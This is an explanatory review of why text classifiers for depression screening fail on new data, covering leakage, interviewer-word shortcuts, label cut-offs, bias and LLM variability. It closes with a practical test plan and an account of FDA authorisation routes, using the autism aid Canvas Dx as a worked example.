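A text classifier can score almost perfectly on its developer's own interviews and fail on someone else's. Ishikawa and Duke showed this in their 2026 audit of a public model that screens Chinese interview transcripts for depression. The model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, estimates a probability of depression from each list and averages the probabilities. It flags anyone whose average is at least 0.5. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt the model and tested it on held-out people from its own dataset, CMDC, where it had an F1 score of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.98.

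F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Ishikawa and Duke tested the model, unchanged, on four other collections and measured its performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for people with depression and the F1 for people without it. One collection, PDCH, consists of psychiatric consultations with scores on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. For PDCH, they tried three cut-offs for who counts as depressed.

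| Test data | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), depressed from 8 points | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, depressed from 17 points | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, depressed from 24 points | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

The English and Italian rows, which Ishikawa and Duke treat as supplementary, are an unfair test of a model built for Chinese, but the Chinese rows are hardly better.

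### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

If the AUROC is near 0.5, the model ranks people with the condition above those without it no better than chance, and no threshold will help. If the AUROC is reasonable but the macro-F1 is poor, the threshold is in the wrong place. The poor result on MODMA looks like a threshold problem, while on PDCH at the two higher cut-offs the model seems to have lost its ability to rank.

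The macro-F1 scores imply that the threshold of 0.5 no longer separated people into two groups. In E-DAIC, 86 of the 275 participants counted as depressed. A model that flagged all 275 would have an F1 of 2 × 86 ÷ (275 + 86), or 0.476, for the depressed group and 0 for the others. The average is 0.238, which matches the published score. The three PDCH scores fit a model that flagged none of the 62 patients, and the MODMA score fits one that gave all 36 people the same label.

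A developer can repair a misplaced threshold by choosing a new one on local data. Ishikawa and Duke also gave E-DAIC transcripts to a general-purpose language model that they had not trained for the task, and asked it for a probability of depression. It ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.825, but the best threshold was about 0.15. At that threshold, it found 58 of the 86 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 51 of the other 189. A clinic that assumed 0.5 was the right threshold would have missed more of the depressed participants.

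The outside samples are small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC on MODMA runs from about 0.48 to 0.86, so the model might rank people fairly well there or not at all. The interval for PDCH at the highest cut-off runs from about 0.25 to 0.60, so it doesn't show that the model ranks patients backwards. But chance cannot explain a fall from 0.98. The audit can't identify the cause, because the collections' patients, questions and definitions of depression all differ. Experiments that change one of these at a time are more informative.

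### Learning from the interviewer

In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) studied the American interviews that were later expanded into E-DAIC. An animated character called Ellie, operated by a hidden person, asks questions from a set of 191 prompts, and each participant's label comes from their PHQ-8 score. The team trained one version of a model on only the participants' words, which had a macro-F1 of 0.85, and another on only Ellie's words, which had 0.88. Flagging only the people whom both versions flagged raised the macro-F1 to 0.90, the highest then published for a text-only model on this dataset.

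Ellie's follow-up questions revealed who had reported a depression diagnosis. Ellie asked those people how long ago they had been diagnosed, and then whether they still went to therapy. A model can therefore use the question "do you still go to therapy now" without seeing the reply. A second type of model, given only Ellie's half of the conversation, scored 0.84 using the later part of each interview, where these questions come up, and 0.60 using the earlier part. The evaluation set had only 35 people, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.88 means little. The more important finding is that a model did well without access to the patient's words.

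The problem Ellie poses also occurs with human interviewers. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found it in ANDROIDS, where interviewers were told to say as little as possible. One model scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the patients'. On separate test sets, the same type of model did better with the interviewer's words than the interviewee's on E-DAIC (0.56 against 0.40) but worse on DAIC-WOZ (0.53 against 0.68), so the shortcut may not be reliable even within one family of interviews.

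Classifiers can also pick up clues from what the doctor says. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports that, in recordings of ordinary primary-care visits, clinicians said "I" more often and used fewer numbers when the patient had depression. A tool that transcribes the whole consultation may be partly detecting the doctor's suspicion of depression, and that signal won't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

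Many published results are open to this objection. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, reviewed 66 papers that used the DAIC-WOZ interviews and found that 28 (42%) had fed the interviewer's words to the model. Ishikawa and Duke argue that their language model avoids the problem because it was never trained on which prompts go with which label. That seems too generous, because the model received the whole dialogue and could infer a diagnosis from a question like "how long ago were you diagnosed?" without that training.

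### The same person in training and test data

If a developer cuts interviews into short passages and assigns the passages at random to the training and test data, the same person ends up in both. The model can then match that person's habits of speech to the label it was trained on. Danylenko and Unold found this fault, called leakage, in six of the 66 papers, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell.

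They also measured the effect of leakage by training models to predict PHQ-8 scores from short passages, with and without it. For audio, leakage cut the average error on the validation data from 5.0 points to 3.6, but the model trained with leakage did worse on new people than the one trained without it. For text, the error fell only from 4.8 to 4.5, which could be chance. Leakage probably lowered the error more for audio because a voice identifies a person better than a few transcribed sentences do. None of the models trained without leakage beat a program that predicts the average score for everyone.

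Leakage can be far worse when developers create extra training examples by rewording real ones. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of 262,276 Reddit records about four conditions. Its 35,000 schizophrenia records came from only 500 original posts, reworded by swapping synonyms and deleting words. In an ordinary random split, every schizophrenia record in the test data came from the same original post as a record in the training data. The same was true of half the test records across all four conditions.

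The usual way to remove overlap between training and test data is to search for near-identical texts and delete them. This search caught 29% of the test records, but 30% of the remaining records were still reworded versions of training posts, or the originals from which training posts had been reworded. The reliable way is to split the original posts into training and test sets first, then reword only the training posts. Boulila and colleagues report that an earlier mental-health study's macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when Hammad and Rababah made a similar correction.

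### Topic words and forum names

Splitting the data properly does not help if the model can guess the label from the topic, which is often possible when developers label posts by forum. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) describes four Reddit collections on which models reach F1 scores of about 93% to 99%. Scores this high suggest that the task is easy, because clinicians do not agree that closely about who is depressed.

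Some datasets leave out the most obvious clues. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) describes one that drops diagnosed users' posts in mental-health forums and any post with a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with depression". In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) instead blanked out obvious words to test a model that tells posts in anxiety forums from posts in general ones. These words, such as "anxiety", "panic" and the names of medicines, appeared in 71.9% of anxiety-forum posts and 0.7% of general-forum posts. Removing them lowered F1 by less than one point, from 89.3%, and Utsa concludes that the model had learned deeper signs of anxiety, especially self-focus.

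This test is weaker than it looks. The model used only 13 measurements of each post, such as its sentiment, its length and the number of times the person wrote "I" or "me". The anxiety words themselves were not inputs, so blanking them could change little except the sentiment scores. The comparison posts also came partly from AskReddit, a forum for putting questions to strangers. Someone asking a question there has less reason to write "I" than someone describing their own week, whether or not either is anxious. Utsa also compared the measurements with 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews, and nine of 12 were consistent. But the interviews' labels concern depression, and the comparison did not test the model's accuracy.

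Ishikawa and Duke measured how much a text model's prediction of depression depends on what a person is talking about. They used another language model to pick out passages with many depressive symptoms and passages with few from the same participant's interview. On average, the text model's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the passages with many symptoms, while an audio model's prediction hardly changed.

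A clinician would also learn more from a patient who talks about sleep and guilt, so this is not a fault in itself, but it limits where such a tool can work. If a company tested its tool on interviews that ask about mood and then sold it for reading messages about appointments, the messages would often contain nothing the tool could use. In the study by Moon and colleagues, people recounted one happy and one painful memory. A general-purpose model had an AUROC of 0.67 with the painful memories and 0.57 with the happy ones.

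A classifier can even use a text's layout as a shortcut. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2026) compared a language model's internal responses to symptom descriptions from six clinical sources. The responses to one source differed from all the others because it was written as bullet points, and the team had to rewrite all the descriptions in the same style before continuing. A tool tested on patients' own messages could misread a GP's referral letter for the same reason.

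### Labels that change with the cut-off

Changing the definition of depression can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In the PDCH results, raising the cut-off from 8 to 24 points more than tripled the macro-F1, from 0.127 to 0.446, although the AUROC got worse. The model had apparently labelled everyone as not depressed. The macro-F1 scores imply that this was right for only 9 of the 62 patients at the lowest cut-off and for 50 at the highest.

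Questionnaire labels also depend on the cutoff score. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, 103 of 189 people count as depressed if the cutoff is 5 points on the PHQ-8, but only 57 do if it is 10.

Merging datasets can create further inconsistencies. Boulila and colleagues combined five public collections and, to make the labels match, counted bipolar disorder as depression and stress as anxiety. These changes may be workable for the team's experiment on combining models. In a screening service, however, counting bipolar disorder as depression is a serious problem, because antidepressants given alone can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder.

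### Race, language and transcription

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared the Facebook posts of Black and White Americans with their PHQ-9 scores. Wang (2024) summarizes the results in *Large language models for depression prediction* and gives the correlation between predicted and actual severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

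| Trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model worked poorly for Black users, and training it on Black users' posts made no difference. Frequent use of "I", one of the best-known markers of depression, was associated with depression in White users but not in Black users.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is very public, and that people who expect prejudice may express their distress only in private conversations, where a model might detect it. This is plausible, and it matters for tools that read therapy referrals or chatbot conversations. It is a reason to run a separate test on private text. Until someone does, a company cannot assume that its tool works equally well for both groups.

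The same marker, first-person pronouns, is unreliable in some other languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that these pronouns contributed little, partly because Chinese writers often omit the subject of a sentence. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between the pronouns and severity in Korean, which also drops them, although all the participants had bipolar disorder, which may have hidden a link. Translating the text into English first could make the marker less reliable still, because the translator has to supply the missing "I" and the count would partly reflect the translator's choices.

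Transcription also adds errors. Watawana and colleagues used automatic speech recognition on E-DAIC, and about 15% of the words were wrong when checked against the original transcripts. In one excerpt, the interviewer tells a depressed participant "Thanks for watching!", which the software almost certainly made up. Many errors are harmless, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer about suicidal thoughts. Speech recognition also tends to make more mistakes with dialects and accents that were rare in its training data, so the error rate for some patients can be much higher than the average.

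A company might explain its tool by saying that it detects self-focused or negative language, which sounds reassuringly psychological. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested whether counts of such word categories improve predictions in five English and Chinese collections. As a control, they gave each participant someone else's counts. The real counts had no reliable advantage after correction for multiple comparisons, though a test on only five collections could have missed a small one.

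### What large language models change

Many newer tools send the patient's text to a large language model along with written instructions, called a prompt. This avoids some of the older problems, since a model that has never been trained on a clinic's data cannot memorise that clinic's patients. It also creates new problems, and the FDA is still consulting on how to benchmark generative AI.

**The wording of the prompt** can change a model's accuracy. Moon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, either to estimate a person's PHQ-9 score or to say whether the person was depressed. At a cut-off of 5, the AUROC was 0.709 for the score estimate and 0.648 for the depression question. For the slightly older GPT-4o, the wording made almost no difference (0.701 and 0.696). A prompt tuned for one model may therefore not suit another. A third model, built for mental-health text, did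 not follow the instructions or gave no clear answer for 303 of 740 people.

**Answers can vary** when the same text is submitted twice, because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. Ishikawa and Duke turned this randomness off. A company can do the same, although a model that runs on another firm's servers may still give slightly different results. The variation affects people near the threshold. Asking the model to rate its confidence does not seem to help, since in the study by Moon and colleagues, performance got worse among the people with the highest confidence ratings.

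**The test data may have been in the training data.** Reddit posts are public, and developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text. Ishikawa and Duke think this is much less likely for the DAIC interviews, which researchers must apply to use, but they cannot rule it out because nobody outside the developer can inspect all of a model's training data. Research papers also print excerpts from the interviews. The safest test uses text that patients wrote after the model's training ended and that has never been online.

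**Silent updates** can invalidate earlier test results. If a tool depends on another company's model, that company may replace the model without the clinic knowing. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 barely changed the AUROC for a cut-off of 5 (0.701 to 0.709), but the flags improved. Their agreement with the labels, measured by the Matthews correlation (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), nearly doubled from 0.165 to 0.320. A service that monitored only AUROC could miss a similar decline.

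### The best recent results

The strongest results from 2025 and 2026 look similar until one asks how far the test was from the training data.

| Study | Result | Test data | How external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulila and colleagues | Macro-F1 0.84 | Reddit posts labelled by forum or topic | Same collection, after removing reworded copies |
| Ishikawa and Duke | Macro-F1 0.72 | 275 American interviews | Same collection, holding out each person in turn |
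| Tieleman and colleagues | AUROC 0.88 | 422 users of the chatbot Ash | Same app |
| Moon and colleagues | AUROC 0.84 | 740 Korean accounts of two memories | Same study |
| Moon and colleagues | AUROC 0.83 | 265 people's recordings about daily stress and mood | Different task, same research team |
| Moon and colleagues | AUROC 0.88 | DAIC-WOZ interviews | Different country, language and task |

Only the last row is a properly external test, and its seemingly impressive result owes little to Moon and colleagues' training of GPT-4.1. For people scoring 10 or more, training on 80% of the Korean narratives raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.84 on the other 20% and from 0.78 to 0.83 on the daily recordings, but only from 0.875 to 0.880 on the American interviews. The phrases behind the model's predictions in those interviews included "not currently in the therapy", the kind of treatment history that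 Ellie's questions bring out.

The chatbot study by Tieleman and colleagues used the most realistic text, since people were talking about their lives in their own words. At a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, the model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%, and 91% of its flags were correct. That last figure is high because about four in five of the app's users scored 10 or more. Among 1,000 clinic patients, 100 of whom had depression, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 92 correct flags and 324 false alarms, so only 22% of flags would be correct. The model was also poor at identifying people who were well, placing only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band.

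An AUROC of 0.88 from ordinary conversation is still encouraging enough to make an outside test worth paying for. But all the depression labels in the table come from questionnaires or from where and how people posted. None of these studies shows how well a text tool finds people a clinician would diagnose in a service that had no part in building the tool.

### A test plan for a text tool

The cheapest checks come first so that a service can reject a poor tool before paying for interviews. The limits are a matter of judgement, and the service should write them down before it sees any results.

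1. **Trace the data.** Ask the developer where the labels came from, whose words the model reads, and whether the team separated people before cutting up or rewording their text. Stop if the developer cannot show that nobody appears in both the training and the test data. If the only labels are forum names or people's own statements about a diagnosis, treat the tool as untested.

2. **Take the patient out.** Have the developer train versions that see only the interviewer's words or only the length of the text. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, recommends a check on length because a random split cannot reveal this kind of shortcut. Stop if either version comes close to the full model. Then blank out the names of conditions, medicines and treatments in the patients' text. If most of the accuracy disappears, the tool mainly recognises people who already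 know that they are ill, and a service should not use it to find new cases.

3. **Freeze the tool and repeat the test.** Fix the model version, prompt, settings and threshold, and run a few hundred texts several times. Repeat with small changes to the prompt and layout. Stop if the supplier cannot fix the version or give notice of changes. A service might tolerate different flags for 1% or 2% of people, but at 10%, chance would play too large a part in deciding who gets an assessment.

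4. **Test the ranking on new people.** Use recent text from the intended setting, an interview as the reference standard, and enough cases for a useful margin of error. If the service has to rely on existing records, it can at least separate them by person and date. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) trained on users who first appeared before 2022 and tested on those who came later. Stop if the confidence interval for the AUROC includes 0.5, or if the tool ranks people no better than the PHQ-9 or an ordinary language model that costs much less.

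5. **Test the threshold.** Count the missed cases and false alarms at the supplier's threshold. If the ranking is good but the flags are not, choose a new threshold using half of the people and check it on the other half. Stop if the second half still falls short of the minimum sensitivity, or produces more flags than staff can follow up.

6. **Test groups and transcripts separately.** Report sensitivity and specificity for each language, ethnic group and major dialect in the service. For speech, compare the flags from automatic transcripts with those from transcripts that a person has corrected. Do not use the tool for a group in which it misses the minimum, or in which there are too few cases to tell. If correcting the transcripts changes many flags, stop until the transcription improves.

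7. **Keep a private test set.** Store some of the labelled texts where no supplier can train on them, and run them again before accepting any new version of the model or prompt. Reject the new version if its accuracy falls below the limits from the earlier steps. If the number of people flagged changes sharply, go back to step 5, even if the AUROC is the same.

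## Obtaining authorisation in the United States

In the United States, how much evidence a company needs to get a screening classifier authorised depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices carry the least risk and rarely need a review. Their makers follow general controls, such as registering with the agency, running a quality system and reporting injuries. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes separately for each type of device. Most class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the company must show that its device is safe and effective without relying on an earlier product.

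According to an order in the Federal Register (2022), American law automatically puts any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 in class III, however harmless it is, until the FDA moves it. A company can avoid premarket approval in two ways. If a comparable device (a "predicate") is already legally on sale, the company can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent, meaning as safe and effective. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request.

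When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and the device can serve as a predicate for others. Competitors can then use the less burdensome 510(k) route, so they spend less on authorisation than the first company did.

### How Canvas Dx reached the market

Canvas Dx, a machine-learning aid for diagnosing autism, took the De Novo route. Its maker, the Californian company Cognoa, applied in November 2020, and the FDA granted the request seven months later, although the law gives the agency 120 days. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* reproduces the FDA's account of its decision, which describes a prescription tool for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent, caregiver or health professional. Clinicians may not use it as the only basis for a diagnosis.

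Three people supply the input independently. A parent or caregiver answers questions in a phone app and uploads videos of the child. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers questions about the child's behaviour. The child's clinician completes a third questionnaire. The algorithm uses these answers and does not analyse the video. It produces a score from 1 to 6. A score above an upper threshold gives "Positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), and a score below a lower threshold gives "Negative for ASD". If the information does not support a reliable answer, the tool returns "No Result", which Cognoa has since renamed "Indeterminate".

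Cognoa tested the tool in a prospective study at 14 American sites. A specialist at the site diagnosed each child using the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and avoided stating any conclusion while a camera recorded the session. A second specialist elsewhere reviewed the video and the child's medical history. If the two disagreed, a third reviewed the case and the majority decided. Neither families nor clinicians saw the tool's result, and the people who supplied the input did not see one another's answers.

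This is a stronger reference standard than most depression classifiers have had. The children recruited also suited the tool's intended purpose, because there were concerns about all of them and none had yet been diagnosed with autism. Cognoa excluded children whose records it had used to develop the tool, so the study was an external validation.

The trial also excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness, fragile X syndrome and several other conditions, and families who lacked sufficient English or a suitable smartphone. The label warns that results may be unreliable for children with the excluded conditions. Some of these conditions often occur alongside autism, so clinics will see children the trial did not cover.

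Of the 711 children who enrolled, 126 did not complete the tool's inputs and another 160 did not complete the specialist assessment. That left 425, or 60%, for the analysis. The FDA's summary does not compare these children with those who dropped out, so it is hard to tell whether the losses affected the results.

### A result for one child in three

Cognoa's preset goals were a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. The tool gave no result for 290 of the 425 children (68%).

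| Tool's output | Autism | No autism | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| All | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The FDA calculated accuracy for the 135 children who received a positive or negative result. The last column of the table below uses all 425 children, so a child without a result is not counted as correctly flagged or correctly cleared.

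| Measure | Classified children (95% confidence interval) | All children |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63 of 64, 98% (92% to 100%) | 63 of 122, 52% |
| Specificity | 56 of 71, 79% (68% to 88%) | 56 of 303, 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 63 of 78, 81% (70% to 89%) | The same |
| Negative predictive value | 56 of 57, 98% (91% to 100%) | The same |

Both predictive values met their goals, even at the lower ends of their confidence intervals. But the study only had to measure the share of children who received a result, with no minimum for that share. A company could meet accuracy goals like these by moving the two thresholds so far apart that the tool gave a result only in obvious cases.

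Declining to answer is better than guessing, and a clinician may welcome a fairly reliable answer for a third of patients. The tool's usefulness depends on what happens to the rest. If a clinic refers every child with a positive result or no result to a specialist, it will refer 368 of the 425 children (87%), including 121 of the 122 who are autistic. If it refers only those with a positive result, it will refer 78, of whom 63 are autistic. The first policy is much safer, but it spares only 57 families a specialist assessment.

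The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, which was 29% in the trial. Suppose a clinic uses the tool on 1,000 children, 100 of whom have autism, and the tool fails to give a result at the same rates as in the trial, for children with and without autism. It would correctly flag 63/122 of the autistic children, or about 52, and wrongly flag 15/303 of the other 900, or about 45. The positive predictive value would be 54%, below the trial's goal of 65%, and about 737 children would get no result. By this calculation, the tool would meet the goal only where at least 15% of the children had autism.

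Applying the published sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 79% to all 1,000 children gives a positive predictive value of 34%, which is too low because the tool gave no result for 77% of the children without autism but only 48% of those with it. When a tool gives no result for some people, the calculation needs to include how often this happens in each group.

### What the FDA accepted and what it required

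The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. It described the number of false negatives (one) as low and the number of false positives (15) as moderately low. It did not treat the 58 autistic children without a result as missed cases, since the label recommends further testing for them. It added that children wrongly treated for autism might still benefit, because they already had developmental problems that had raised concern.

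The agency's case that the tool leads to earlier diagnosis is weaker. It compared the average age at diagnosis in the United States, 4.3 years, with an average of 2.8 years in the trial. But the trial admitted only children under six and gave them a specialist assessment regardless of the tool's result, so they would have been diagnosed early without the tool. Showing that the tool speeds up diagnosis would require a comparison with similar children whose clinicians did not have it.

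The special controls that the FDA wrote for this type of device have four parts:

1. **Clinical testing** must show that the device performs as intended under the expected conditions of use. It must cover sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, using a reference method of diagnosis.
2. **Software documents** must include verification, validation, a hazard analysis, a detailed technical description of the algorithm and a cybersecurity assessment.
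3. **A usability assessment** must show that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly.
4. **Labelling** must explain every output, summarise the clinical tests and their results, describe how the company chose the cut-offs, and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

In Cognoa's usability assessment, primary-care clinicians worked through simulated cases, and all of them understood what each output meant. The controls for this device type do not set a minimum for any accuracy measure or for the share of patients who get a result. Later companies must measure their tools' performance and publish the figures, but they negotiate with the FDA over how good those figures must be. The eye-tracking test EarliPoint was able to use the 510(k) route because the device type already existed.

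### Changing the model after clearance

A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. This is awkward for machine learning, since developers improve models by retraining them. In April 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a predetermined change control plan for Canvas Dx, which lets Cognoa make three kinds of change without another submission:

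- It can move the two thresholds.
- It can retrain the model on new data from the same kinds of patients and inputs.
- It can add questions about behaviour to the existing questionnaires, provided that nobody needs a separate test to answer them.

Cognoa did no new clinical testing for this submission. It argued that the device was identical to the one the FDA had already authorised, and the agency agreed that it was substantially equivalent. The performance figures came from the original trial. (The 2025 summary misprints the confidence interval for the share of children who received a result. The original figures give 32%, with an interval of 27% to 36%.)

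The plan addresses the tool's main weakness, because moving the thresholds closer together would give more children a result. But the children between them are presumably the hardest to classify, so accuracy would probably fall unless the model also improved. Cognoa has to evaluate every update under a protocol that the FDA has reviewed. The public summary does not give the minimum accuracy required of an update or the number of newly diagnosed children needed to test it. The 2021 figures may no longer apply, so a clinic should ask which version it is using and request that version's results.

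### A text-based screener for depression

A company with a classifier that checks patients' messages for signs of depression could not use Canvas Dx as a predicate, because that device type covers only autism in children. In its briefing for the November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA lists other types of authorised mental-health device, including software that delivers behavioural therapy and computer tasks that measure attention in people who may have ADHD, but it lists nothing that screens for depression. The company would therefore probably need to submit a De Novo request. If the FDA decided that special controls could not manage the risk, for example because services would use the tool to rule out suicide risk, the company would need premarket approval.

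The briefing is inconsistent about precedents. It states that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices the FDA had authorised was for mental health, but it also counts autism as a mental illness and lists autism diagnosis aids among the authorised mental-health devices. One of these aids, Canvas Dx, uses machine learning. According to the minutes of the meeting, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said more narrowly that no authorised device used *generative* AI for a mental-health condition, which is consistent with the authorisation of Canvas Dx.

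Kintsugi came closest to setting a precedent for depression. Its chief executive, Grace Chang, told the committee about an upcoming De Novo submission for the company's voice test, and complained of long regulatory cycles and uncertainty about who would pay for such tools. The following year, the company announced that it was closing its commercial operations.

A company that follows Cognoa's example would do better to set goals for sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients who get a result than to copy Cognoa's goals for predictive values. In a clinic where 10% of patients have depression, a program that labels everyone healthy has a negative predictive value of 90%, which is above Cognoa's goal of 85%. Cognoa's goal of 65% for positive predictive value would be very demanding in the same clinic. A tool with 85% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 95% to reach it, and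 the PHQ-9 has a specificity of about 85%.

The trial would also be larger. Canvas Dx's figures are based on 122 autistic children. Finding 122 people with depression at 10% prevalence would take 1,220 participants with complete data, or about 2,000 enrolments if the dropout rate were the same. Each participant would need a diagnostic interview.

The requirement to describe the algorithm in technical detail could be another obstacle. Many newer text tools rely on another company's large language model, and the screener's maker may know little about how that company trained it and be unable to prevent unannounced changes. Canvas Dx's change plan covers changes that Cognoa makes to its own model, which are much easier to control.

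If the FDA authorised such a tool, makers of rival text screeners could seek 510(k) clearance. At the November hearing, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, an American think tank, argued that this route is inappropriate for AI mental-health devices. Two text classifiers can have the same purpose and analyse the same kind of message but fail on different patients, so the success of one is weak evidence that the other works. Special controls that require clinical testing of each new product, as the autism controls do, would address much of this objection.

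### Diagnosing depression without a clinician

At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults. It then asked about three over-the-counter versions. The first would treat people who already had a diagnosis. The second would diagnose and treat depression in undiagnosed people without a clinician. The third would do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

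According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee considered all three much riskier than the prescription version. Members thought the first might be acceptable for mild depression, with strong evidence. For the second, they said accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they believed AI could not do this reliably at the time. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the software to stop or call in help when its output was uncertain or the risk was high. They rated the third as the riskiest, and were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by children and adolescents.

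The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) gives a milder account, which omits the judgement about what AI could not do. It records agreement that such technology could have benefits for diagnosis as well as treatment, and suggests that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. The fuller minutes, which the committee's chair approved, are probably the better guide to the members' views. Models have improved considerably since then, but a company would need a clinical trial to show that the judgement is out of date.

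The committee was considering software that both diagnoses and treats. A screener that sends everyone it flags to a clinician is less risky, because the clinician can still rule out thyroid disease or bipolar disorder. But someone with depression who receives a reassuring result at home may decide not to see a doctor.

Several speakers at the public hearing disagreed about which products count as wellness products. Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under existing policies, and told the committee that it repeatedly informs users that Ash cannot diagnose. The company could hardly call Ash a wellness product if it added its model's estimates of users' PHQ-9 scores and presented them as a measure of depression. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public register of FDA-cleared mental-health tools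 so that patients and clinicians could tell which tools had been cleared.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The paper also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal powers to carry out the ideas in it. It contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

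Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the paper defines generative AI as models that produce new content resembling their input data. That definition covers a chatbot that interviews people about their mood, and probably also a general-purpose language model instructed to estimate the probability of depression. It probably doesn't cover a conventional classifier that turns text into a score, even if both models read the same referral letters.

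Risk depends on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The first runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice.

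A screener that gives a doctor a probability of depression resembles the paper's example of a non-directive output, a cardiovascular risk score. The same model would probably rank higher if it told members of the public whether to seek help, because they cannot easily check its output. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive. Under the FDA's wellness policy, by contrast, softer wording can keep an app out of device regulation. The paper also counts unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a company could not make a screener safe by having it send everyone to an emergency department.

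**Evaluation before sale** would have two stages, which the FDA compares to the training and assessment of doctors. The first, benchmarking, puts the finished product through standard tests without patients. The tests cover ten areas, including whether the software recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, gives consistent answers when someone rewords the input, and works for people with different dialects and levels of literacy. They would expose several of the faults that text classifiers have shown on new data. The company must test the product as patients or clinicians will use it, because results for the underlying language model are not enough. The paper also acknowledges that a model may have seen public test questions during training.

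The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the product works in realistic conditions. The paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. The company runs the software on existing patient records.
2. It runs the software alongside normal care but hides the output from staff (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the software's output on real cases.
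5. The company runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Cognoa used a prospective study for Canvas Dx, but under this approach not every device would need one. For a depression screener, existing records would be a poor substitute, because many people with depression have no diagnosis on file. Shadow deployment is more promising. The tool could read real messages without affecting anyone's care while researchers conducted diagnostic interviews with the patients. The paper would also allow a language model to judge the results, if it was independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. That may be reasonable for grading a chatbot's advice, but a language model's judgement could not replace the diagnostic interviews.

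The proposals leave much undecided. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, an article on an FDA law blog, Lenz (2026) observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts whether new names will help. Lenz also notes that the paper does not explain how a company should set standards for a product whose outputs vary. Covington finds no indication of how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to classes I, II and III. Covington expects the standard for safety and effectiveness to stay the same.

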